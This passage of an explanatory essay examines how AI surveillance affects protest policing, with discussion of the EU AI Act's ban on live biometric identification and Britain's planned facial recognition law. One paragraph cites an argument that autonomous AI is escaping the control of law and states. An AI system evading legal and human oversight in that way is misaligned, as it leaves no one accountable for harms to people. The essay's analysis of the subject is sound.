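The first step is hard to dispute, and there are good examples of the second. In Manila in February 1986, marines stalled when ordered to fire on a rebel-held camp surrounded by civilians, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the next day. But soldiers obeyed in Beijing in 1989, so this restraint is unreliable. Force-free methods may weaken this restraint even without AI, because slowing a phone network troubles the conscience much less than shooting at a crowd.

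The third step is only partly true so far, because facial recognition can find a protester but officers still have to make the arrest. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This changed police staffing but did not end human policing. The remaining staff may also gain power, since one technician might be able to disable a system that replaced hundreds of officers.

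Fewer staff would still make secrets easier to keep. Suppose each official involved in an unlawful operation has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent with 200 officials (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and about 5 per cent with five. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

The incentives in the fourth step are real, but governments also have reasons not to use AI. A government that faces elections can lose votes over intrusive technology, and one that buys AI from abroad becomes dependent on the supplier.

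The last step of the argument is the most doubtful, because courts and elections can restrain a government even if no police officer refuses an order. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while losing their influence over what the state does. They compare this with oil states that don't need their citizens' taxes and so respond less to what they want. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. The argument is therefore strongest for countries that automate their police before they have built other checks on power.

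Engineers could also design AI to refuse unlawful orders. Such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened recruit, but a government that wants obedience has little reason to buy it.

### How AI could help protesters

AI could make police easier to hold to account. Software can record every search, who made it and what it returned, whereas an officer may decide to watch someone without leaving a trace. Investigators can also rerun the software on test cases, which they can't do with an officer's past judgement. Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud system called SlimmeCheck and found it was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens. The city dropped it after a series of bias audits.

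But a log's usefulness depends on what people enter in it. Police must give a reason when they search the American licence plate network run by Flock Safety. Sania and colleagues report that these reasons are often so vague that audits can't detect misuse. They looked for features that enable abuse and left features that limit it for later work, so their study can't show which are more common.

AI might also reduce violence. If police can find the one armed person in a crowd, they have less reason to clear the whole square. This benefit depends on police using the information to narrow their response. If they use it to control protests they would previously have left alone, they could interfere with more people even as injuries fall.

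AI may make authoritarian governments less secure. People who know that software monitors their posts have good reason to hide their opinions, so a government that relies on this monitoring may not notice discontent until it is widespread. Whoever runs the surveillance system could also turn it against the leader. A government may be able to avoid both risks by collecting better information in other ways and dividing control of the system among rival agencies.

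In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is escaping the control of law and of all states, including authoritarian ones. If so, protesters would gain little, because nobody could be held accountable for what the systems did. The argument fits today's protest policing poorly, because people can sue a police force that uses facial recognition, as Ed Bridges did in Wales. Veitch's concern would be more serious if police let AI agents choose targets and impose penalties without anyone approving each decision.

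### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places. This means identifying people at a distance, as they pass, from their faces or other physical features. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It has three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
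- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing them to. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused. Joining a banned march isn't on the list of serious crimes, so police can't use live identification to fine marchers. But if they have good reason to think a murder suspect will attend, they could seek approval to scan everyone who walks past.

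The Act is more permissive about identifying people later from recorded footage, which it classifies as high-risk but doesn't ban. Police who search footage for a particular suspect need approval from a judicial or administrative authority, at the latest within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Every search must have a link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person.

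Whether identification happens live or later may make little difference to protesters, because either can lead to a fine. Where the rules require a link to an offence, a government can create that link by making the protest itself an offence.

The two sets of rules have different timetables. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk uses, including later identification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as 2 December 2027, without suspending the ban on live identification.

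Another part of the Act bans AI that manipulates people, but only if it causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". A false message that persuades someone to miss a march might not qualify. The Act also doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns Britain against copying the Act, arguing that its safeguards are vague and easy to get around.

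### Britain's cameras came before the law

Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. The UK Government's December 2025 consultation paper, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, describes the legal basis as a patchwork of common law, data protection law and human rights law. Sania and colleagues cite researchers at the University of Essex who found that the police operating the cameras had wide freedom to decide what use was proportionate.

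Critics and supporters of facial recognition both wanted clearer rules. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objected that police use of the technology had spread without specific legislation. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) said the existing law gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence.

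The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) promised an independent watchdog, a legally binding code of practice and independent testing for bias. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology. The government had already spent £11 million on tripling the number of camera vans.

The planned law would allow police to use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. The second condition would rule out very few large protests. The Metropolitan Police watchlist has about 17,000 names, and London has about 9 million people. If everyone on the list lived in London and was as likely to protest as anyone else, a march of 10,000 would include about

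10,000 × 17,000 / 9,000,000 = 19

people on the list. Even if they were only a tenth as likely to come, police could expect two. Protection for protesters would therefore depend mostly on how strictly the law defines proportionality.

It would also depend on who is on the list. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival in London, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. Many people would support those checks, but the example shows that police can use a watchlist to check on people as well as to find people they want to arrest. The law would need to prevent police from adding someone merely for attending protests.

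William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but warned in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that live facial recognition conflicts directly with the right to peaceful assembly. He asked how the law would measure proportionality, which safeguards it would leave to the code of practice, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. When he published the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is due to contain the new rules.

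The legal reform group JUSTICE had asked the government to pause the rollout of new vans during the consultation. It also wanted ministers to drop a separate bill's proposed offence of concealing one's identity at protests. Such an offence makes the rules on cameras more important, because wearing a mask is one of the few ways people can attend a protest without being identified.

### What further reforms would fix and cost

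The British plans and the AI Act's rules on biometric identification would not apply to phone shutdowns or acoustic devices. Broader reforms could add some of the steps that are missing between an official's decision and a protester's remedy.

Parliament could require police and ministers to record and justify any measure that significantly limits a protest or identifies the people at it, whether or not anyone is injured. Police who cleared a square with a painful tone would then have to record it even if nobody went to hospital. The rule would also cover new devices without Parliament having to add them to a list. Officers would have to spend time on the records, and lawyers would argue about which measures were significant. Exempting minor instructions given openly, such as asking marchers to keep left, would avoid the least useful paperwork.

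Separate authorisation for each assembly would require someone outside the police or the ministry to decide whether a method was justified. In the hypothetical march, a minister would have had to explain to a judge why thousands of peaceful people should lose their phone service. The drawback is that authorisation takes time. In an emergency, officials could be allowed to act first and apply within 24 hours, but by then the march would be over. Judges who hear only from the police may also approve almost everything. Appointing a lawyer to argue for the protesters would make the hearing fairer but more expensive.

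People can't complain about something they don't know happened, so officials should also have to give public notice. A sign beside the cameras or a message from the phone company would help people work out what happened and whom to sue. But a notice could also keep nervous people away and warn a dangerous suspect. Police could make it less frightening by explaining whom they are looking for and when they will delete the images. If advance notice would defeat a legitimate operation, police could publish the notice afterwards.

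An agency would find it harder to change its records after a complaint if each device or database automatically sent a log of every command or search to an outside body. In Belgrade, such a log could have helped establish whether anyone switched on a police sound device. In Maine, the judge could have used one to see whether agents had created records on the observers. Requiring a case number as well as a written reason would make it easier to check searches whose stated reason is vague.

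The main danger is that the log could become another list of protesters, which hackers or a future government could misuse. It should record which official searched and why, but as little as possible about the people searched for. The log also wouldn't show that an officer had taken a photograph on a personal phone.

Naming an officer who can stop the operation would make it harder for agencies and companies to blame one another, as the Canadian government and banks could over the frozen accounts. The person who signs should be the one who made the decision. Otherwise, a junior officer could take the blame for a minister's decision. Publishing names could expose officers to harassment, so the outside body could keep them confidential until a complaint or court case required their disclosure.

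Independent tests of acoustic devices could establish safe distances for children and for people who can't cover their ears. Independent tests of facial recognition could show how often it misidentifies people in a crowd, and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups. Testing takes time and money, and engineers would have to repeat it after major software updates. It also can't settle whether police should use a system at a protest. More accurate facial recognition makes marchers more likely to be identified and fined, so improving the software could deter more people from protesting.

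All these reforms depend on an outside body that the government can't easily ignore. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so more detailed rules would do little to protect protesters there. In a country with independent courts, outside logs would probably help most, because judges and complainants need to know what officials did before they can use any other safeguard. But the law would have to require those logs even for methods that injure nobody.
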